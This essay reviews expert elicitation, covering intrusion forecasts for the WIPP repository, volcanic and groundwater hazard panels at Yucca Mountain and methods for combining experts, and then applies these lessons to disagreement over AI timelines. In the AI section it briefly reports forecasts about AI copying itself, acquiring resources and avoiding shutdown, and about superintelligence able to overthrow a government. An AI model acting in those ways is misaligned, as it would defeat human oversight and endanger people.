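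Three of the teams gave probabilities for more advanced technology in the future. Southwest's was about 0.5, Boston's about 0.8 and Washington B's 0.9. The forecasts are not quite comparable, because Southwest's is the chance that technology would keep advancing. It leaves out the team's seesaw societies, some of which would surpass today's technology before losing it.

More advanced technology could make intrusion more or less likely. Better scanning might let prospectors look underground without drilling, while better machines might let them dig more cheaply. The Southwest team imagined automated "moles" tunnelling through rock and warned that intruders might come from any side, where a surface marker would not help. The Washington A team thought that machines unharmed by radiation would make drillers more willing to take risks, and that the people directing the machines might become overconfident.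 Hora and colleagues end with open questions, including whether autonomous robots will explore for minerals and whether technology will remove the need to read.

The 0.158 for "machine intrusion and tunnelling" is the total for Washington A's radical-increase future, in which the team also expected ordinary drilling and excavation. No one separated machine intrusion from these, so the figure is not an estimate for machines alone.

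The Boston team thought robots might be 100 times as capable in 100 years. It first mentioned "autonomous and intelligent" robots in its forecast for 1,000 years ahead, as the upper end of a range that started at none. Some AI forecasters now expect software to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

### What the experts thought of their forecasts

Hora and colleagues write that "predicting what the future will be is folly", but they think it useful to ask which futures are possible. They consider the qualitative findings perhaps the most valuable, especially the list of ways people might break into the site and the conclusion that no government is likely to last long enough to guard it. They accept that the analysis can never be complete, because nobody can think of every possible intrusion.

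The Boston team was blunter about its own work. It wrote that no expertise or method exists for forecasting intrusion over 10,000 years with any confidence, and that a future historian would wonder how it had missed the most important factors. It still gave probabilities because Sandia had asked for them.

The team recommended repeating the exercise about every 25 years if WIPP opened. Counting from the study, the first repeat would have been due around 2015. Under EPA's final rules, DOE had no use for a repeat in its licence applications.

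### What became of the numbers

DOE at first intended to use the forecasts. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, by the Environmental Evaluation Group, which reviewed WIPP for New Mexico, describes how DOE had chosen to predict the drilling rate from expert judgment about future societies and about whether markers would survive and deter drillers. EPA had instead suggested between 3 and 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years.

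EPA's final rules then prescribed the drilling rate and an unchanging society, so DOE could not base its application on the panel's forecasts.

The panel's figures also show why a regulator would hesitate to rely on such forecasts. WIPP must have less than a one in 10 chance of releasing more than 1 unit, and DOE's models predict almost no release unless someone intrudes. If the chance of intrusion is 0.010, 0.037 or 0.069, WIPP meets this limit however much waste a borehole brings up. If it is 0.202, DOE has to show that most intrusions would release little. The choice between equally qualified teams could therefore settle part of the case without any study of the salt, even though no evidence could show which team was right.

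The study had more influence on the markers. Two of the four teams had suggested that Sandia consider leaving WIPP unmarked, because a monument might attract the curious. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993) describe a second panel's conclusions on the subject in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*. The panel's first principle was that the site must be marked, which EPA's standard already required. The panel also wanted the messages to be truthful and communicated in several ways, such as through languages, pictures and scientific diagrams, and it wanted the markers made of materials with little value to recyclers. Using several means of communication would help against the illiteracy in Boston's stories, and using low-value materials would help against the theft. EPA later refused to let DOE assume that markers would reduce drilling.

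### A different approach in Nevada

About ten years after the WIPP panel met, assessors tried expert elicitation at two disposal sites for low-level waste on the Nevada Test Site, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (2001) justifies the method much as Sandia had, on the grounds that more data could do little to reduce the uncertainty about who would control the land or how future societies would live.

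In the Nevada exercise, scientists and members of the public worked together to project how homesteads and communities might develop nearby. The question was narrower than Sandia's, because the scenarios focused on people drilling through the waste for groundwater. Residents may know more than a physicist about where people would settle in a desert and how they would get water, but that knowledge becomes less useful over thousands of years.

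Earlier assessments in Nevada had assumed that someone would break in within the 10,000 years. The elicitation was a first step towards replacing that assumption with a probability. WIPP did the opposite, replacing forecast probabilities with a drilling rate that makes intrusion almost certain.

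## How disagreement about physical hazards was elicited and combined

The panel that forecast New Mexico's future societies had almost nothing to measure. Scientists who study volcanoes, earthquakes and groundwater have evidence, but near a repository it may consist of only a few events, which they interpret differently. Repository programmes used expert elicitation for these questions too, and developed it much further.

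The best example is the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain. Small volcanoes have erupted nearby several times in the past few million years, many of them in or near Crater Flat, the basin just west of the mountain. Magma rises in dikes, thin steep sheets that can be kilometres long. A dike that cut through the tunnels could destroy canisters and carry waste to the surface. DOE needed the yearly probability that a dike would cut through the tunnels, and in the mid-1990s it asked ten earth scientists to estimate it.

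### From a question to a probability

Formal elicitation is slow and expensive. Bonano, Hora and colleagues (1989), in *Elicitation and Use of Expert Judgment in Performance Assessment for High-Level Radioactive*, add that a fully documented process gives critics more to attack, and advise programmes to save it for carefully chosen questions. For example, in *Expert judgment as input to Waste Isolation Pilot Plant performance-assessment calculations*, Sandia National Laboratories reports asking experts how much radioactive material would dissolve in WIPP's brine, because it had too few experiments and its earlier calculations had shown that this amount strongly affected the results.

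The people who know a site best often work for its builder, so experts without a stake in the answer are hard to find. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) describes a solution from a study of reactor safety. The organisers let an employee of a pump manufacturer, who knew how a pump performed under severe stress, give evidence to the panel without joining it.

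*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reports that the organisers of the volcanic study considered more than 70 nominees and invited 17. Ten accepted, and three of the other seven cited possible conflicts of interest. One of the ten, Bruce Crowe, had studied the site's volcanoes for years at Los Alamos, but nearly all the others were new to the data.

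The experts also need training in probability and clearly worded questions. Winkler and colleagues recommend a "clairvoyance" test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will there be volcanic activity near the site?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as activity, how near, and by when. Interviewers should also ask about extreme values first, since people who begin with a central estimate tend to stay too close to it.

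The volcanologists then split their question into parts: how often volcanoes would erupt, where, and how far and in which direction the dikes would run. The organisers divided the region into squares one kilometre across. If *λᵢ* is the yearly rate of eruptions in square *i*, and *qᵢ* the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository, the yearly frequency of a hit is

*ν* = Σ *λᵢqᵢ*

Each expert could give several answers to each part and weight them by how likely they were to be right. The real models had many branches, but in a simple case with two, an expert who gives 60% weight to a model that yields 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 40% to one that yields 5 × 10⁻⁹ has a mean of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

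The study took about 18 months and included four workshops and two field trips. The organisers interviewed each expert alone for two days and took the notes themselves, so the expert could concentrate on the reasoning. Next, they showed the experts which of their assumptions affected the result most and had them question one another. The experts could then change their answers, and each signed a written explanation that had gone through about five drafts.

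### Ten answers on both sides of the threshold

The table gives the results as hits per billion years, so the screening threshold of 10⁻⁸ a year is 10.

| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09–4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7–18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 1.0–15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3–31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.7–35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0–45 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4–41 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9–47 |
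| Hackett | 30 | 5.6–78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2–74 |
| Combined, equal weights | 15 | 0.5–49 |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest, which happens to match the spread in the futures panel's usable drilling forecasts. Four of the ten experts had means below the threshold, so DOE could have left volcanoes out of its assessment if it had relied on any one of those four. The combined mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ is above the threshold. It implies about a one in 6,700 chance of a hit in 10,000 years, or 1.5% in a million years if the rate stayed the same, although the experts considered only the first 10,000 years. All but one of the experts' ranges include the threshold, so most of the experts were unsure whether the true value was above or below it.

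Later documents give slightly higher means for the same study, probably because DOE changed the repository's layout. The Yucca Mountain Project's public fact sheet puts the chance of disruption at one in 63 million a year, and restates it as a 99.9999984% chance of no disruption. The restated figure sounds far more certain than the study's 90% range, whose upper end is 90 times its lower end.

Most of the uncertainty came from a lack of data. According to Coppersmith and Perman, differences between experts made up only about a third of the total variance, and the rest was each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. About 40% of that second part came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions, and another 11% from deciding how many eruptions each volcanic centre represented. The choice of a model for where volcanoes would erupt contributed about 14%, and the settings of those models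 13%.

Differences between the experts' models seem to explain more of their disagreement. Wendell Duffield's estimate was the lowest because he expected future eruptions to follow the most recent ones and stay in Crater Flat. William Hackett gave some weight to a larger active zone that includes Yucca Mountain itself. McBirney expected the region's long decline in volcanism to continue, while Crowe saw a possible slight increase in the frequency of eruptions. The disagreement about timing hardly mattered, because constant and changing rates gave very similar combined results.

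All the experts treated an eruption as a dike with a length and a direction, and this shared assumption made a larger difference. When the organisers reran the calculation with eruptions as single points, the combined mean fell from 15 to 5.7 hits per billion years, below the threshold. The experts were surely right to include dikes, which are real, but the comparison shows that an assumption they all share can decide the result without showing up in their measured disagreement.

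To estimate whether a different panel would have reached a different answer, the organisers also drew 1,000 imaginary panels of ten at random from the ten real members, allowing repeats. The results changed little, and they concluded that repeating the study would probably not change the result significantly. That conclusion is reasonable if the ten represented their field well, but this test cannot show the effect of a view that none of them held.

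### The 2008 update

DOE had to repeat the study. An aerial magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested that more buried volcanoes might lie nearby than the first panel had assumed. DOE convened a new panel in 2004, with several of the original experts, and drilled into some of the magnetic anomalies.

According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008), most of the buried volcanic rock turned out to be more than five million years old. The youngest buried volcanoes were about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres to the south. These findings were mostly reassuring, but the 90% range widened to between 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷, with the upper end about 170 times the lower. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly.

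The range grew partly because the experts considered more theories of where and when volcanoes erupt, and more complicated arrangements of dikes. One expert's model in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) depends on a "critical assumption" that future eruptions will favour the Amargosa trough, a geological basin that contains Yucca Mountain, but drilling could not directly confirm this assumption.

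The update supports the first panel's mean, which barely changed after years of new work, but suggests that the panel's range was too narrow at the top. In DOE's 2008 licence application, volcanic intrusions were among the largest contributors to the calculated dose.

### Advocates and evaluators

The volcanic study followed a procedure developed in response to a disagreement about earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated these hazards at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their mean estimates for the same sites differed greatly. In one, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory questioned individual experts without holding workshops. In the other, the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, formed six teams that met repeatedly to discuss the evidence.

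The two sponsors and DOE set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to sort this out. It concluded that many of the main pitfalls lay more in how people organised such studies than in the earth science. Its guidance, drafted in 1995 and published in 1997, distinguishes a proponent, who argues for a particular theory, from an evaluator, who weighs all the theories, including any of their own. One person can do both at different times. Michael Sheridan, for example, first presented his own method for predicting where volcanoes would erupt, and later had to weigh it against the alternatives.

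The committee aimed to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that informed scientists would hold if they had done the study themselves. Scientists therefore don't need to agree, but if they disagree for good reasons, the final distribution should be wide enough to include their positions.

The guidance offers four levels of study, to suit how complex, contentious and important a question is:

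- **Level 1:** a small team reviews the literature and estimates the range of views.
- **Level 2:** the team also contacts the researchers who hold those views.
- **Level 3:** the team brings the researchers together in workshops, where they debate the evidence.
- **Level 4:** a panel of evaluators each produce a probability distribution, and a facilitator combines them.

The volcanic study was close to Level 4. At the last workshop, the organisers asked the panel whether it represented the views of the wider field, and the panel said yes. This is weak evidence, because other experts in the field had not been through the same 18-month process and nobody could ask them.

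The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed this weakness in new guidance in 2012. A study should now represent the range of "technically defensible interpretations", which evaluators judge from the evidence without guessing what an imaginary community would think. Evaluators still have to decide which theories are defensible, and those they reject get no weight. The 2012 guidance also treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally acceptable to regulators, and a 2018 revision gave fuller instructions for all four levels.

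The method has since spread to nuclear sites in several countries. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, commissioned a Level 3 volcanic study that ran from 2021 to 2024. Bebbington describes its seven-member evaluation team in *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*.

### Averages and weights

Suppose that expert A puts the yearly chance of an event at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and expert B puts it at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their arithmetic average is

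(5 × 10⁻⁸ + 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

and their geometric average, the square root of the product, is

√(5 × 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5 × 10⁻⁹

The first average is above the screening threshold and the second is below it, so assessors have to model the event only if they use the first.

The arithmetic average depends mostly on the highest estimate, so it would hardly change if B's estimate were 10⁻¹⁵. It is appropriate if A and B are equally likely to be right, because the overall probability is then half of A's figure plus half of B's. But it lets one expert whose estimate is far too high dominate the result. The geometric average treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors, but a single estimate of zero makes the average zero.

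The arithmetic average of the ten volcanologists' means is 1.46 × 10⁻⁸, and the geometric average is 1.07 × 10⁻⁸. Both are above the threshold, though the geometric average is only slightly above it. Leaving out the two highest means would lower the arithmetic average to 1.03 × 10⁻⁸.

Another dispute is whether every expert should count equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts give ranges for quantities that the organisers know or can soon find out. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain only ten is overconfident and may get no weight. Among those who pass, experts with narrower ranges get more weight, because a range from zero to infinity always contains the true value but is uninformative. If expert B did much better than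 A and received 90% of the weight, the arithmetic average in the example would fall to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, below the threshold.

Coppersmith and Perman argue that equal weights were justified because the organisers had chosen qualified experts, given them all the same data, and made them defend their views. The experts also agreed to equal weights. The committee's guidance allows a facilitator to use unequal weights if, for example, an expert refuses to consider other theories, but the organisers found no such problem.

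These are good reasons to trust the panel's effort and fairness, but they don't measure its accuracy. Well-prepared experts can still give ranges that are too narrow. Cooke and a colleague later compared the two approaches on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting experts by their test results did better in 26 of the studies. Cooke has an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison covers only questions with known answers.

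That last point is the main difficulty for repositories. Nobody has a record of predicting dikes over 10,000 years, so the test questions would have to cover something else, such as the ages of other volcanoes. An expert who knows those ages well may still choose a poor model of where the next volcano will erupt. With only ten or so questions, luck also affects the scores. Even so, volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat have used Cooke's method since the 1990s to advise on an active volcano, and many of their forecasts can soon be checked. At Yucca Mountain, the organisers could at least have tested the experts and published both averages.

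### When the experts agreed: water in Yucca Mountain

When experts disagree, readers at least know to be careful. For much of the 1980s and early 1990s, scientists working on Yucca Mountain broadly agreed that very little water flowed down through the rock where DOE planned to put the waste, usually estimating less than one millimetre a year. The climate is dry, and in their models water soaked slowly through tiny pores and entered the larger cracks only when the rock around them was nearly saturated. On this view, rain would take thousands of years to reach the waste.

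DOE then dug an exploratory tunnel, and scientists from Los Alamos tested the rock for chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine. Small amounts occur naturally, but nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s produced far more, and it fell with rain around the world. In 1996 the scientists reported high levels at several places in the tunnel, mostly near faults. If they were right, some water had traveled from the surface to the tunnel in about 50 years.

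Opinion changed quickly. In 1997 DOE held a formal elicitation with seven experts on water flow, whose combined estimate was roughly ten millimetres a year, at least ten times the usual earlier figure. The chlorine-36 was only part of the reason, because it showed that a little water could travel fast along certain cracks but was weak evidence of the total amount. Moisture measurements in shallow boreholes, underground temperatures and ordinary chloride in the rock also indicated more water than the old models allowed.

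A few years later, the U.S. Geological Survey led an attempt to confirm the chlorine-36 results with new samples. Lawrence Livermore did not find the high levels, but Los Alamos still found them in some samples. The laboratories had prepared the rock differently, which can change how much old chlorine mixes with the new, but the study's final report in 2006 left the discrepancy unexplained. Researchers in Sweden had a similar dispute over whether others could reproduce measurements of copper corrosion.

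Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if their errors are fairly independent. Suppose that each of *n* experts has an error with variance *σ*², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55*σ*². Two experts with independent errors would do slightly better, at 0.5*σ*², and adding more experts to the correlated group could never bring its figure below 0.5*σ*². The formula also assumes that the experts share no bias, since averaging would not reduce a shared bias.

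The early agreement about water at Yucca Mountain depended heavily on one shared model of how water moves through dry rock, which hydrologists had few chances to test before the tunnel was dug. Asking more hydrologists who used the same model would have added little. The later, higher estimates did not depend on a single model or measurement. When the chlorine-36 results came into doubt, the moisture, temperature and chloride measurements still supported them.

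## Expert disagreement about when transformative AI arrives

AI forecasters often disagree by decades, whereas hydrologists at Yucca Mountain agreed too readily. As of the end of 2026, some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, while the median member of a panel of more than 300 experts expects an easier milestone around the middle of the century. Many of these people read the same papers and use the same AI systems, so differences in evidence alone don't explain the disagreement.

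### Surveys and the effect of wording

Most large surveys ask AI researchers for a date or a probability. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected answers from 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by about 2040 to 2050 machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and a 90% chance that they would by 2075.

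In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" as 2047. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other researchers in the survey, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, answered 2116.

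An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Both questions would pass the clairvoyance test, so clear wording did not prevent the inconsistency. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. A reader who saw only one of the dates would badly misjudge what researchers expected.

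The next survey in the series, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Researchers' views on policy matter too, because many timelines assume that nobody slows AI down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

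### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. It will survey participants roughly monthly for three years, whereas participants in most surveys answer only once. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, about 60 superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public.

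The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

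The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median but omits the condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The institute also has a footnote with a stricter definition of AGI that requires the system to beat the top human performance.

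The panel thought AI was more likely to transform society soon than these dates suggest. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their median forecast gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may think AI could transform society before it meets the definition of AGI. Part of the difference may also come from comparing an average with a median.

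For questions like these, someone must later decide whether the event has happened. LEAP uses a vote, so its AGI question asks whether more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. An earlier question, which used a vote less carefully, asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the average predicted share for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress.

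The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid would answer 23%, as would someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably misread the question, and recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions for scoring. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings held.

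### Named forecasters in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, but gave a 10% to 20% chance of runaway AI progress within three years. Erdil's 2025 episode on the same podcast was called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, which is 14 years away, though the earlier title is only a rough guide to what Erdil forecast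 then.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. This is Dwarkesh Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI, by a vote of the panel | About 40% by 2050 |
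| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | AI research speeds itself up enormously | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date for transformative AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. For example, even if AI finds new drugs quickly, clinical trials will take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test the drugs.

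The LEAP experts answered months before the others, so the table exaggerates the disagreement if they have since changed their forecasts too. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, though, 74% of the panel's participants changed their forecast of AI's impact by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

### What the disagreement is about

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Patel could agree with Kapoor and colleagues on when AI will be able to do any expert's work on a computer, and differ from them only on how long AI will then take to transform the economy.

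Forecasters also differ in what evidence they have and how much they trust it. METR's study of Anthropic, which moved the AI Futures Project's forecast to 2027, estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times.

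Personal experience also matters. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who said that their experience of using AI at work looked nothing like Patel's account. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI is less useful because it learns poorly on the job, and still thinks so. The newer argument is about AI research, where Patel thinks this weakness matters less.

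That argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to such progress, because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't need to know why they work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. Both observations can be correct, but they leave open how much of AI research consists of checkable problems, and better measurements of AI's success in mathematics won't resolve that.

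Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens once AI does the research. The question is whether better software can keep producing better software without more chips. A simple model shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose that software efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, and that doubling the efficiency also doubles the rate of research. Each doubling then takes

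2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it takes about 1.35 times as long.

If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take about 17 months if *r* is 1.5 and almost 18 years if it is 0.7. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything measurable today and still be more than 16 years apart because of a modest difference in *r*. The model leaves out the limited supply of computing power for experiments, which would slow progress.

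They may also start from different priors, the probabilities they gave an acceleration before looking at the recent evidence. Suppose both think this evidence is five times as likely to appear if an acceleration is coming as it is if none is coming. Someone who started at 5% should now be at 21%, and someone who started at 20% should be at 56%. These invented priors produce roughly the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo without any disagreement about the evidence. Erdil says the evidence isn't strong enough to justify high confidence, which fits this explanation but could equally mean that Erdil thinks the evidence itself is weak.

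### What structured debates found

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opposing groups together to find out why they disagree. Both exercises were mainly about catastrophe, so they are only indirectly relevant to timelines.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Over about four months, they made forecasts alone, argued in teams and read other teams' reasoning, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Few people changed their minds, and at the end the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

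In 2023 the institute had a smaller group, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, discuss the subject for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would put the risk if it turned out to be true.

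The best short-term crux was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important tasks by 2100, so they were not simply disagreeing about whether powerful AI would come.

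The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, with a median of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics thought societies usually change slowly and wanted strong evidence for any exception, while the worried group thought a new kind of intelligence could easily be an exception. This suggests that priors and models of change explain more of the gap than definitions or near-term evidence do. But the organisers chose people with opposed views, and 22 participants are too few to represent either side. The result also predates the evidence that persuaded Patel.

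### What repository methods would add

Decomposition would help most, because it would show which part of the question drives the result, as it did for the volcanic hazard. The chance of a runaway acceleration before 2029, for example, has two parts:

*P*(acceleration) = *P*(AI research automated in time) × *P*(acceleration | automated)

Suppose one forecaster gives automation a 70% chance and what follows, given automation, an 80% chance, for a total of 56%. Another gives 60% and 25%, for a total of 15%. Adopting the first forecaster's view of automation would raise the second's total only to 17.5%, while adopting the first's view of what follows would raise it to 48%, so they should spend their time arguing about what follows.

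LEAP already does some of this. Its fourth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked how AI might speed up AI research. The ninth, in May and June 2026, asked about risk under different rates of progress, so people who disagree about the rate can still use the results. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

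Breaking a forecast into parts can introduce errors. Forecasters may multiply the probabilities of the parts as if they were independent when they aren't or, like the WIPP panel, give detailed estimates that contradict their overall ones. If a forecaster's estimates contradict each other, the organiser should ask the forecaster to explain the difference.

AI forecasters already record their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) draws on 1.7 million words of explanation from participants. It attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. In the volcanic study, disagreement accounted for about a third. But the volcanologists had built models as well as written explanations, so the organisers could remove the dikes and rerun the calculation to see how the result changed, which isn't possible with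 a single argument in a survey answer.

The evaluator's role would be harder to reproduce. Kokotajlo and Erdil each argue for a position, and a procedure like the volcanic study's would also require each to assign a probability to the other's model. Organisers might let employees of AI companies give evidence to the panel but not sit on it, as those of a reactor study did with a pump manufacturer's employee. This would keep some of the best-informed people off the panel. The companies would also have to share confidential data with every evaluator, because giving experts equal weight makes little sense if only some of them have seen the main evidence.

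Pace is also a problem, since the volcanic study took 18 months. An AI panel of the same length that began in mid-2025 would be finishing now, and much of its early discussion would be about systems that newer ones have far surpassed. A small team that interviewed the main proponents every few months would be more practical, even if it were somewhat less thorough.

### Scoring the forecasts

Unlike repository assessors, AI forecasters can check some of their predictions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored near-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on the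 resolved questions, so the scores didn't settle which group's extinction forecasts to trust.

Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, compared more recent forecasts with what happened. Some of the figures are Todd's own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
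| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

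Forecasts have been furthest off on tests of AI ability and closer on use and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment so far. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they predicted for six months ahead usually happened within six to 18 months.

These results are a good reason to give more weight to people who expected rapid progress, though how much more is less clear. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If a reader started out trusting an expert at 81% and one at 30% equally, a solution by AI in that period should raise the first expert's weight from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30), or 73%. That is a moderate change for such a striking event, and it applies most directly to the experts' views on mathematics.

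Questions about whether something will happen by 2040 also favour optimists for now. They can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only in 2040, so forecasters who were too optimistic have not yet lost points on them. Questions that can resolve only on a fixed date, like most of those in the table, avoid this bias.

Many of the misses also have a common cause. In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts missed on several tests at once. Those misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, just as agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share a model.

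Resolution rules can also exclude events that nearly match the forecast. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

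The larger doubt is whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions. Groups' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, so the study doesn't test forecasts for 2050.

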